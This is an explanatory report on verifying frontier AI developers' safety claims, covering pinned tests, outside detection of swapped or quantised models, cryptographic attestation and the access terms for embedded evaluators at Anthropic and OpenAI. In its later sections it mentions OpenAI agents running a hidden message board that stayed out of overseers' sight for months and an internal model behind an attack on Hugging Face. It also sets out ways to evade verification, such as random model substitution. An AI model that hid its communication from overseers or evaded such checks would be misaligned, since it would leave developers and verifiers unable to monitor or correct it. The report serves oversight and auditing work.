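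Once every area has a verifier, replication becomes more valuable. With two independent verifiers in each area, the chance of finding the fault rises from 80% to 96%, or to about 89% if half of their errors have a common cause. A developer that cannot afford eight verifiers should assign second verifiers where a wrong answer would do the most harm. One example is the claim that a monitor would detect sabotage, because claims about a model's clean record depend on it.

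Verifiers can also get some replication with less effort if each keeps its own question and redoes a small random part of another's work, chosen after the other has finished. Suppose a verifier has graded 200 transcripts and got 20 of them wrong. A random sample of 20 has about an 89% chance of including at least one of the mistakes, and another verifier regrading the sample with a different method would have a good chance of spotting it.

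## Pinned tests that show when a claimed state has changed

A developer may change a model only a week after several verifiers agree that it is safe enough. Developers keep training their models, rewriting the standing instructions, adjusting safeguards and moving to new chips, and nobody has time to repeat a full evaluation after every change. It takes much less work to check regularly whether the system is still in its *claimed state*, meaning the model version, safeguards and settings that the developer says are in force. In a *pinned test*, the tester freezes the inputs, settings and expected result, so that a failure indicates that the system has changed from its recorded state.

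### Changed is not the same as unsafe

The idea of pinned tests comes from software engineering, where programmers often have to modify old code that nobody fully understands. Before changing it, they run it on chosen inputs, record the outputs, including any mistakes, and write automated tests that expect the same outputs. If a later edit changes one of them, a test fails. Michael Feathers called these "characterization tests" in *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (2004), and many programmers call them pinning tests. "Pinned test" is not an established term in AI governance.

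A characterisation test cannot show that an output is right. If a payroll program has always rounded tax the wrong way, the test passes while the mistake remains and fails when somebody fixes it.

Pinned tests of AI systems have the same limit, so their value for safety depends on an earlier evaluation. Suppose a verifier tests the invented coding agent at checkpoint 41, with its action monitor on, and finds 6 harmful runs in 600. If pinned tests detect no change a month later, the verifier has some reason to keep relying on that result. If they detect a change, the result may no longer apply, though the agent could have become safer. If the original evaluation missed a serious fault, that fault is probably still there after a year of passing pinned tests.

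### Running a pinned test

For the coding agent, the verifier saves the tasks, the harness, the grading rules, the settings and the result. It also asks the developer to keep a working copy of checkpoint 41.

The verifier then needs proof that nobody altered these files later. A *digest* is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file with a public formula such as SHA-256. Changing one character in the file produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. The verifier gives the digests to an outside party, such as a government institute, before the first scheduled run. The institute can then settle a dispute about the files without having held the tasks. If a short file contains only "6 harmful runs in 600", someone could compute the digest of every plausible result until one matched, so the verifier adds a long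 random number to the file before computing the digest.

The verifier runs the tests after every announced update, and also on a schedule to catch unannounced changes. It compares each result with the expected one using a rule it fixed in advance. If a test fails, the verifier repeats it to rule out chance, then runs it on both the live system and the stored copy of checkpoint 41.

| Checkpoint 41 today | Live system today | Developer's change log | Likely cause |
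|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Lists a relevant change | Intended change |
| Passes | Fails | Lists nothing relevant | Fault or undisclosed change |
| Fails | Fails | Either | Broken test, or a fault in equipment that both use |

Even when a change is intended, the verifier has to decide whether the original evaluation covers the new version before recording a new expected result. Contracts and the law determine who must act on an alarm and how fast.

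### Exact pins and statistical pins

Some parts of a claimed state are files that do not vary by chance: the weights of checkpoint 41, the agent's standing instructions, the monitor's settings and the list of workloads the monitor covers. An exact pin compares each file's digest with the recorded one, and a single mismatch proves that the file has changed. But even correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions will cause a mismatch, and the pin will miss a fault in the software that runs the model, which can ruin the model's answers without altering any pinned file.

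A pinned test of a model's answers needs to compare them statistically, because the same model often answers the same question differently. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, had five language models trade in a simulated market. In 450 pairs of runs that began with identical prompts, the first responses matched only 44.9% of the time. A verifier who required identical text would therefore get frequent false alarms. Xue also points out that a model name without a date refers to whatever the provider was serving at the time, not to a fixed version.

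A two-sample test allows for this variation. It estimates how often two sets of answers would differ at least this much if they came from the same source. Suppose a pinned prompt asks a model to pick a colour:

| | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (1,000 answers) | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| This week (50 answers) | 20 | 20 | 10 |

If nothing had changed, the combined figures imply that this week's 50 answers should include about 29.5 blues, 15.2 greens and 5.2 reds. For each of the six cells, the verifier squares the gap between the observed and expected counts, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results:

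χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected ≈ 9.3

An unchanged model would produce a value this high only about 0.9% of the time, so the model or its settings have probably changed. The test uses the model's colour preference only because it differs between models and is easy to measure.

Xue's experiment also suggests a way to pin the harness separately from the model. Xue replayed the models' stored responses through two versions of the market simulator, one with ideal trading conditions and one with delays and higher costs. Because the responses were identical, the difference in returns came from the simulator. A verifier can likewise run the same saved transcripts through its grading software every month. If the software uses fixed rules and the score for a transcript changes, somebody has changed the software.

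### What regular testing costs

A verifier who runs many statistical tests will get false alarms. With 40 tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, an unchanged system sets off two false alarms per round on average, and at least one in 87% of rounds. Staff who investigate two false alarms a week will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

A verifier that runs 40 pinned tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, will get an average of two false alarms per round even if the system hasn't changed. The verifier could divide the 5% by 40, so that each test raises an alarm only for a result that an unchanged system would produce 0.125% of the time. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a round just under 5%. It could instead repeat each failed test on fresh runs and count only a second failure, which reduces the average to one false alarm every ten rounds. Both options make real changes easier to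 miss. For example, a test that catches a given change 80% of the time will catch it twice in a row only 64% of the time.

Rare behaviour is expensive to monitor. Suppose the coding agent's true rate of harmful runs rises from 1% to 3%, and the verifier wants an 80% chance of noticing with a one-sided test at the 5% level. It needs about

n = [1.645 √(2 × 0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 √(0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97)]² / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 605

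runs for the reference and the same number in every later round. The 0.02 is the average of the two rates, 1.645 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.842 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection. Weekly testing would take more than 31,000 runs a year. With the stricter 0.125% alarm level, each round would need about 1,460 runs. To detect a rise from 1% to 1.5% at the ordinary level, it would need about 6,100.

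The verifier can save money by collecting a large reference, since it pays for that only once. If it knew the old rate exactly, each round would need about 260 runs, and a reference of several thousand runs brings the number close to that. The verifier can save much more by using quick tests that are sensitive to any change in the model, then measuring harmful behaviour only after an alarm.

### Detecting a changed model from outside

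Researchers developed such tests mainly to protect customers. Many people use a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send it requests, and the company running the API often did not make the model. That company can save money by substituting a smaller model or by *quantising* the right one, which means storing its weights less precisely. The customer sees only the answers, as does a verifier without inside access.

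Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared answers from hosted models with answers from the weights that the models' maker had published. Their test collects an average of ten answers from each source to each of 20 to 25 prompts. It takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. The distance between the sources is

(agreement within source A) + (agreement within source B) − 2 × (agreement between A and B),

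where each term is an average over pairs. If both sources run the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To judge whether it is too large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sources many times and see how often chance alone produces a distance as great.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, by quantising them or adding a hidden statistical mark to their text. The median detection rate was 77.4%, but detection was much worse for 16-bit weights, the mildest quantisation they tried. They then tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models, from nine companies, in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose versions all passed. The paper discloses this. The code is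 public, so others can repeat the test.

The same study shows why a detected change is weak evidence about quality. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of sources with the gap in their scores on a programming test and found only a moderate correlation (R² = 0.392). Some pairs were far apart even though both sources scored badly, because they were wrong in different ways.

#### Looking at probabilities

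A model computes a probability for every possible next token before it picks one, and some APIs report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These contain much more information than the chosen token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the reported log probabilities. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over several replies and compares the averages over time.

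The new method was tested on 290 altered versions of five open models. It scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation of changed from unchanged models. The method of Gao and colleagues scored 0.670, and a set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878. The new method could detect a single step of further training. At the prices for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly monitoring for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues and $332 for the algebra questions.

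Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 hosted models from ten companies every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. They counted a shift only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Of these changes, 34 affected models with openly available weights, which users might expect to be especially stable. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. Some of the shifts may have come from new chips or software rather than new weights. An outside test cannot show which of these caused a shift, which is one reason a verifier also needs the developer's change log.

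#### Looking only at answers

Only 23% of the hosted models that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, reported these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method that works without them. It searches for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most probable token, so a slight change to its weights has no visible effect on most prompts. On a border input, a slight change can break the tie, and a model that used to alternate between two answers starts giving only one.

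To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. To monitor the model, the tester then collects three answers to each of five border inputs. If two tokens are exactly tied on each input, an unchanged model gives three identical answers to any one input a quarter of the time, but does so on all five only about once in 1,000 rounds.

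Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 hosted models this way for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They could match one to Together AI's public change log, where the company reported that it had begun redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The causes of the other seven are less certain.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use simple choices like the colour question. They ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the answers with a stored reference of 1,000 answers per question. Each question yields a p-value, the probability that an unchanged model would give a result at least this unusual. To combine the five, they average

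tan[π(½ − p)]

and convert the average back into one p-value. A very small p-value becomes a very large number, so one clear difference can set off the alarm even if the other questions reveal nothing. If the colour question gives 0.9% and the other four give 50%, the combined figure is about 4.7%, just low enough for an alarm at the 5% level.

Miao and colleagues substituted each of 16 recent models for each of the others, giving 240 combinations. For the four claimed models they studied most closely, the test reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. But for some models, the test also reported a change when only minor settings had been altered. This is a nuisance for a customer who wants to know whether a reseller is cheating, but a safety verifier should usually want to know about altered settings, since they are part of the claimed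 state.

### When Claude's answers got worse

These methods detect a change that affects all or most requests, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes changes that affected only some of them.

On 5 August 2025, an error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of the model's requests. A wrong setting introduced on 25 August caused some Claude models to sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers or make obvious mistakes in code. An update in the same week exposed a fault in the software that prepares models to run on Google's chips. The fault could make a model skip the most probable next token.

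Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation late in the month and deployed its main fixes between 2 and 12 September. Its existing evaluations had missed the problem. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still complete a task, and Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

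A rough calculation shows how hard the early routing error was to catch. If a test normally fails 1% of the time and misrouting raises this to 50% for affected requests, then misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall failure rate to only about 1.4%. A tester would need roughly 9,500 runs per round to have an 80% chance of noticing the increase, assuming the runs were independent. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that a user's later requests tended to go to the same server. A tester who started on a healthy server could have run thousands of requests without seeing the fault, so pinned tests should come from many separate sessions.

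Anthropic traced all three problems to its infrastructure, so a digest of the model's weights might well have matched throughout. Simpler tests would have caught one of them, because English answers should rarely contain Thai script. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters. It also promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the systems that serve customers.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a similar problem in March and April 2026. One of three separate changes was an instruction to be less wordy, which combined with other prompt changes to make the model worse at coding. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. Again, neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the tool reproduced the problems at first. According to InfoQ (2026), staff were using different builds from the public, one bug appeared only in stale sessions, and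 the evaluations were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. A tester would need about 2,300 tasks per round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%.

Anthropic's new remedies included having more staff use the exact public version, testing every change to the standing instructions more broadly, and releasing changes gradually. These steps are sensible, but the company had also promised better evaluations after the first episode, and users still reported the later problems before its tests detected them.

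The faults in both episodes affected quality, not safety, but a safeguard can fail in the same patchy way. If a monitor is missing from 1% of a company's servers, a random check of 60 servers will miss the problem about 55% of the time.

### When the test itself changes

Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to revise a test they meant to keep fixed, such as when models outgrow it or somebody finds a mistake. In January 2026 METR replaced the tasks behind its time-horizon estimates with a new version, Time Horizon 1.1, which had more tasks, including more long ones. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose 56%, from the original 137 minutes to 214, although the model was the same. In March METR corrected its statistical modelling, and estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%. A 20% drop would reduce an estimate of 320 minutes, which Claude Opus 4.5 had in January, to 256. If a developer had promised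 extra safeguards for any model above five hours (300 minutes), the correction alone could have moved the model below that threshold.

METR handled one important part of the change of tasks well. It re-estimated older models' horizons on the new version, so readers could compare new and old models on the same scale. Anyone who compared a new model's score with GPT-5's original 137 minutes would have mistaken some of the effect of changing the test for progress in AI.

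Before retiring the old version of a pinned test, a verifier should run the old and new versions on the stored checkpoint on the same day and record both results. Any difference between them comes from the test, apart from sampling error. If the verifier has lost access to the stored checkpoint, results from before the revision are of little use for interpreting those after it.

Sometimes the expected result is wrong. Xue also tested whether AI models could find planted errors in records of an agent's actions. The answer key listed only one error for some records that contained two, so a model that correctly reported the second lost marks. Xue had kept the responses and could rescore them with a corrected key without rerunning the models. Verifiers who store complete outputs can correct all their past results this way, and should publish the old and new figures together.

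### How pinned tests fail, and what helps

#### Nobody pinned the right thing

OpenAI's agents had used a hidden message board since early May 2026, well before the July attack on Hugging Face. *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"*, an informal blog post from Foretellix, a company that works on testing self-driving cars, argues that the board stayed hidden for months because none of the existing checks could have found it, even if they had been stricter.

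The post recommends a coverage map, a technique from chip and vehicle testing. For an AI system, one side of the map could list the ways the developer runs the model (in training, in evaluations, inside the company and in public), and the other could list the situations it may face. Each cell records the date and result of the latest test of that combination, or that nobody has ever tested it. After an incident on a message board, for example, the developer adds a whole category to the map, such as ways for agents to communicate, and not only a test for that message board. The number of cells grows quickly. Four ways of running a model, ten kinds of request and five kinds of conflicting instruction make 200 cells, and 600 runs in each would total 120,000 per round. Few verifiers could carry out that many, but readers could at least see from a map with 150 empty cells how little the passing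 tests cover.

Pinned tests should include harmless cases. In Xue's audit experiment, the model that most often reported both planted errors also reported errors in 98 of 100 records that contained none. Pinned tests containing only planted violations would have made it look like the better auditor.

#### The developer fits the system to the test

An engineer can train a monitor on pinned tests without intending to cheat. For example, an engineer might see that the monitor missed three pinned violations, add them to its training data, and report that it now catches 99 of 100. If it catches only 80 of 100 new violations, the pinned result overstates how well it detects violations it wasn't trained on.

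A dishonest developer could also recognise the verifier's requests and send only those to the approved model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses this tactic and random substitution, in which a provider uses the wrong model for only some requests. Random substitution is an easy way to avoid detection. If the provider swaps the model on one request in ten, the difference in the average answers shrinks to a tenth, and a verifier needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test of Gao and colleagues to unofficial resellers of AI models, therefore warns that passing does not certify that a provider is serving the right model.

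The best defence is to keep the test tasks secret, send them from ordinary accounts at irregular times, and replace some after each round. A verifier with 600 tasks might replace 100 a month, which would renew the whole set in six months while keeping most tasks from one month to the next. It first runs each new batch on the stored checkpoint to get reference results. Tasks become less secret with use because the developer's servers receive every one the verifier sends, so the verifier should use the most important tasks only once or twice.

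Verifiers also need a guarantee that their tests will keep working. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token method of log-probability tracking on that route. OpenAI may have had ordinary commercial reasons for the change. An agreement with a verifier should require the developer to give notice of such changes and provide another way to run the test.

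#### The expected result moves

Many software testing tools let a programmer overwrite all the expected results with one command. This is convenient after an intended change, but it makes it easy to accept an unintended change without reviewing it.

If the developer makes each new version the reference for the next, small changes can add up undetected. Suppose a pinned test allows the rate of harmful runs to rise by up to 1 percentage point. If every version adds 0.9 points, the rate climbs from 1% to 5.5% over five versions, and every version passes. The verifier should therefore compare each version with the state that received the full evaluation, as well as with the previous version.

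A signed change log makes quiet resets much harder. The developer and the verifier both sign each entry, which records what changed, when and why, along with the old and new digests and the new expected result. Each entry also includes the digest of the one before it, so anyone who rewrites an old entry breaks its link to every later one, and an outside party with a copy of the latest digest can prove it. A developer may still fail to record a change. If a pinned test detects a change that is missing from the log, the verifier has found either a fault the developer did not know about or a change it chose not to record.

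### Proving that the tested model is the deployed one

Statistical tests can show that the developer probably has not swapped the model. Three cryptographic methods could provide firmer proof, but some are closer to ready than others.

Verifiers can already use **digests** to detect changes to a model, by comparing a digest of the weights they tested with a digest of the weights in use. However, a developer could present the right file and run another, which is hard to detect. An embedded evaluator can reduce this risk by computing the digest itself on servers it picks at random. The developer must also register every version it runs, since a quantised copy has a different digest even if it behaves almost identically.

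**Hardware attestation** is a signed statement from a secure processor about which software and data it ran. The chip holds a secret key that its owner cannot extract. As the machine starts, it computes digests of each layer of software and then of the model. The verifier sends a random number, which the chip signs together with the digests so that the developer cannot replay an old reply. The verifier then checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the digests with those of the tested system.

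The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that some of the necessary security features are already common in AI chips. But nobody has yet fully worked out how to confirm what a large AI workload did, or that a finished chip matches its published design. Baker and colleagues, who had hostile states in mind, expect determined cheats to be able to get round these features until research makes substantial progress. Attestation could be useful sooner between a verifier and a cooperating company, where the main dangers are mistakes and shortcuts.

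**Zero-knowledge proofs** would let a developer prove, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced a particular answer, and the verifier would not have to trust the chip. These proofs are still far too slow for everyday use with large models. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. The paper on log-probability tracking cites a later system, zkLLM, that takes several minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are probably much larger.

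Spot checks might become practical first. At five minutes per proof, one machine could produce 288 proofs a day. Suppose the developer used the wrong model for 1% of requests and had to commit to its answers before learning which ones the verifier would pick. A day's random checks would then have about a 94% chance of catching at least one of the wrong-model answers.

The digests or proofs must cover the monitor and its settings as well as the model, since an approved model with its monitor switched off is not in the claimed state. These checks apply only to machines the verifier knows about. Detecting undeclared use of AI chips is a separate problem, for which Baker and colleagues suggest devices that measure power use or intercept the data passing between chips.

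## What verifiers may see, ask and publish

A verifier can compute a digest on a randomly chosen server in minutes, but only if the developer gives them access to the server. Most checks on a developer's claims similarly require the developer to provide something, such as a log, an unreleased model or an hour with an engineer. The terms of access limit what a verifier can find out, and others learn only as much of it as the publication terms allow.

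### Which access fits which claim

A verifier who has only the public interface sees what any customer sees. It can test whether the invented coding agent refuses to attack a stranger's server. A refusal does not reveal whether the model could carry out the attack for a user who got past the filters, so a claim about ability requires a version without safeguards. Other claims require other things:

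| What the verifier gets | A claim it can test | What it still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released product refuses to help build a weapon | Whether the model could help if the filters failed |
| Model without safeguards | The model lacks the knowledge to help | Whether the model is underperforming on purpose |
| The model's written reasoning | The model showed no sign of holding back | What the model works out without writing it down |
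| Weights | Further training does not bring out the missing ability | How the model came to behave as it does |
| Training checkpoints and logs | Training did not reward deception | How the model behaves in daily use at the company |
| Logs of internal use | No model tried to disable its monitor in May | Events that nobody logged |
| Documents | A committee approved the release beforehand | Whether the committee saw the worst results |
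| Staff | Engineers know of no unreported failure | Whether they remember correctly and speak freely |

More sensitive access is not always more useful. A verifier who has the model's weights but no documents cannot check whether a company kept to its pause rule, while dated records and two interviews might settle the question in a day. So it makes sense to start from the claim and ask what evidence would refute it. To check that training stopped during a pause, a verifier would want a list of the jobs run on the company's computers, the dated text of the rule, and an interview with someone who would know if work had continued elsewhere.

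Talking to employees also helps a verifier decide what to look for. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". For example, an engineer may mention an unlisted server that the verifier might not have thought to search for in the logs.

In October 2026, METR described the access it considers adequate for assessing whether a developer's agents are misaligned. For outside experiments on unreleased models, evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). This includes the training code and the simulated environments in which the company trains and tests its agents. The comparison is sensible because most employees of a large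 company cannot open most of its files. A verifier investigating sabotage needs the access that the company's own sabotage researchers have, and has little use for unrelated files.

### Four levels of assurance

The confidence a verifier's report deserves depends on the kinds of access the verifier had and how far it had to trust the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can see this basis for confidence.

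| Level | What the auditors do | What they can conclude | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company | Mainly how one particular system behaves | Yes, as the peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole | How large the company-level risks are, with some trust in the company | A near-term goal |
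| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted, across the company's systems, processes and risks | The same with more confidence, but without ruling out deception | No |
| AAL-4 | Verify enough to do without trust in the company | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | No |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for every frontier developer and AAL-2 for the few closest to the state of the art. They want auditors to see the whole company because a model can do harm without being released to the public, for instance while in use inside the company or after being stolen. An auditor who tests a single model thoroughly may miss both. They also want every finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when any of those conditions is no longer met. Pinned tests could be used to trigger the lapse.

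The levels describe confidence in the audit, not how safe the company is. Auditors could find at AAL-2 that a company's safeguards are poor, and a safe company might never get beyond AAL-1. Readers are likely to mistake the levels for safety ratings.

AAL-2 and AAL-4 differ in how far the verifier assumes the developer is honest. Suppose the coding agent's developer gives a verifier a log of 50,000 runs. At the lower levels, the verifier checks what is in the log. To rule out deception, it would also have to establish that there were no other runs, which means accounting for the company's computers as well as its records. The hardware methods that could help do not yet work reliably at the necessary scale, so Brundage and colleagues are probably right to call the top levels infeasible for now.

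The paper has contributors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would all gain from a larger role for auditors, though listed contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim. It predates the embedded programmes, which have since taken some verifiers beyond what was considered the most advanced practice in January 2026.

### What the companies offered in October

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who knew about the negotiations that followed, who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic had softened its position towards some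 evaluators.

Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and that the evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while the two sides got used to each other. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

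The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry secrets to rivals. Proposed remedies included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, because an organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR reported in its *Updates* in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its public systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive.

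#### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers that the company is developing:

- **First tier:** evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is here while it reviews one chapter of the August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more afterwards.
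- **Second tier:** evaluators receive more information and publish without approval. Anthropic can redact, and they can challenge the redactions in public.
- **Third tier:** evaluators have access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to those of the second tier.

METR is in the third tier. Its six staff have Anthropic hardware and can use internal systems to roughly the same extent as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents or the company's practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it may object publicly as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

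Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture stay off limits. Each exclusion has an ordinary justification, but each weakens some claims. Without customer data, METR cannot see for itself how people misuse Claude. Privilege protects a company's communications with its lawyers, so if lawyers direct the inquiry into a serious incident, its most candid findings may be privileged. Architecture matters to any claim that staff can detect a model's plans by reading its reasoning. Some designs could let a model carry information from one step to the next without putting it into words, and a verifier who knows nothing about the design cannot rule this out.

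The first tier is closer to consulting than to independent verification. A reader of a favourable review cannot tell whether the company allowed its publication only because it was favourable. Anthropic understandably wants to start new evaluators in this tier, but it needs to set a date or condition for moving them up. Otherwise, it could keep its critics there indefinitely.

### OpenAI's four assignments

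OpenAI's November programme gives each of four organisations its own question, time period and access. Apollo Research has four months to examine the company's claims about subversion. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised Apollo access to selected checkpoints and unreleased models, relevant training data, records of when staff intervened in training, its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, and researchers who can explain this material. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo will publish one report on what training rewarded and another on evaluations, internal use and whether monitors would detect subversion.

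METR's main assignment is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it and can sample its checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. In a footnote quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement for a second test of the company's monitors.

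Transluce will study whether OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of any agreement in the programme. Transluce's staff will have six weeks of on-site access to a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, starting in early December. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many old transcripts, selected evaluations and safety case documents. They may ask for more during the assessment, and OpenAI will decide whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what it received and how any refusal affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse lightly.

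Goodfire will study the models' internal workings during training to find faults and help fix them. It will report its findings mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and it fits the Frontier Model Forum's category of supplementation better than verification. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it doesn't count as a fourth outside check.

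#### Working on the premises

OpenAI's protocols include a secure on-site environment. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers in OpenAI's summer pilot with METR and Redwood Research had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. Transluce will also use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI supplies, though it can bring some of its own tools and tests.

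This protects secrets better than sending files to a nonprofit's office, but it could let a developer see which records the verifier opens and in what order. A developer who knows that someone is looking at the logs for 12 May has time to prepare an explanation. A verifier can reduce this risk by requesting large blocks of records at the start, before it knows which ones matter, and sampling at random within them.

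OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, the waiting times between one role and another. Brundage and colleagues want these periods to apply in both directions, so that auditors don't go easy on a company they hope to join soon and employees don't audit their own recent work. In a small field, these waits reduce an already limited supply of specialists. If every specialist spends four months at one company and then must wait 12 months before starting at the next, only a quarter are working at any time, so keeping six at work takes 24. A shorter wait, limited to people who have seen the most valuable secrets, would be easier to sustain.

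#### Approved contacts and company attestation

At OpenAI, Apollo may talk to employees whom the company has approved in advance. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI says assessors can also ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

Apollo cannot report what an employee says in conversation unless it establishes the fact independently or obtains a *company attestation*, a developer's formal written confirmation of a fact that a verifier cannot establish alone. Suppose an engineer mentions that the monitor was off for three days in March. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and, if it finds one, can publish the finding, subject to redaction. If it has no access to those records, it asks OpenAI to confirm the outage in writing. If OpenAI declines, Apollo cannot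 report the outage, but it may disclose that it asked for an attestation and did not get one, and explain how this limits its conclusions.

There is a good case for the rule. People misremember, pass on rumours and describe systems they do not work on, and a company deserves protection from a damaging claim based on one overheard remark. An attestation also puts the company's name to a specific statement, so the company cannot blame a misunderstanding if the statement turns out to be false.

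But the rule is weakest when the employee is right and the company would rather not admit it. A request for attestation can also expose the source. If Apollo has spoken to three people about monitoring and then asks about an outage in March, OpenAI can easily guess who talked, and the next employee may say less. A verifier could reduce the risk by asking for many attestations at once, most of them routine. It could also agree with the company at the outset to receive a monthly statement of every hour the monitor was off, so that no single request points to anyone. METR's October proposals to developers included private interviews with staff, which would help only if nothing done afterwards identifies the person interviewed.

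#### Redaction and disputes

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. Transluce has editorial control of its report under similar terms, but it also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

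Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's deception tests work on a released model but fail on an internal one. It could publish the result for the released model, while the full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public report might then mislead readers even if every sentence in it were accurate. This is a realistic concern because an internal model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. At a minimum, Transluce should be able to state whether its findings on internal models would change a reader's view of the published findings.

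If Transluce objects to a redaction or a refusal of access, it raises the objection first with its contact at OpenAI, then with the company's executives and the committee. It can also go directly to the committee. This is better than letting the manager whose work is under review make the final decision. But the committee is part of the organisation Transluce is assessing, and nobody outside OpenAI has the power to settle the dispute.

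### The two programmes side by side

The comparison below sets METR's terms at Anthropic, the most generous that Anthropic has granted, against those of Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: a team for six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and practices | Apollo: four claims about subversion. Transluce: OpenAI's alignment evaluations |
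| Systems | Roughly what the internal risk teams can use | Selected models, data and records, with more on request |
| Off limits | Customer data, privileged material, architecture | Apollo: whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Employees | Anthropic intends embedded evaluators to talk to staff directly | Apollo: approved contacts, and others with OpenAI's involvement |
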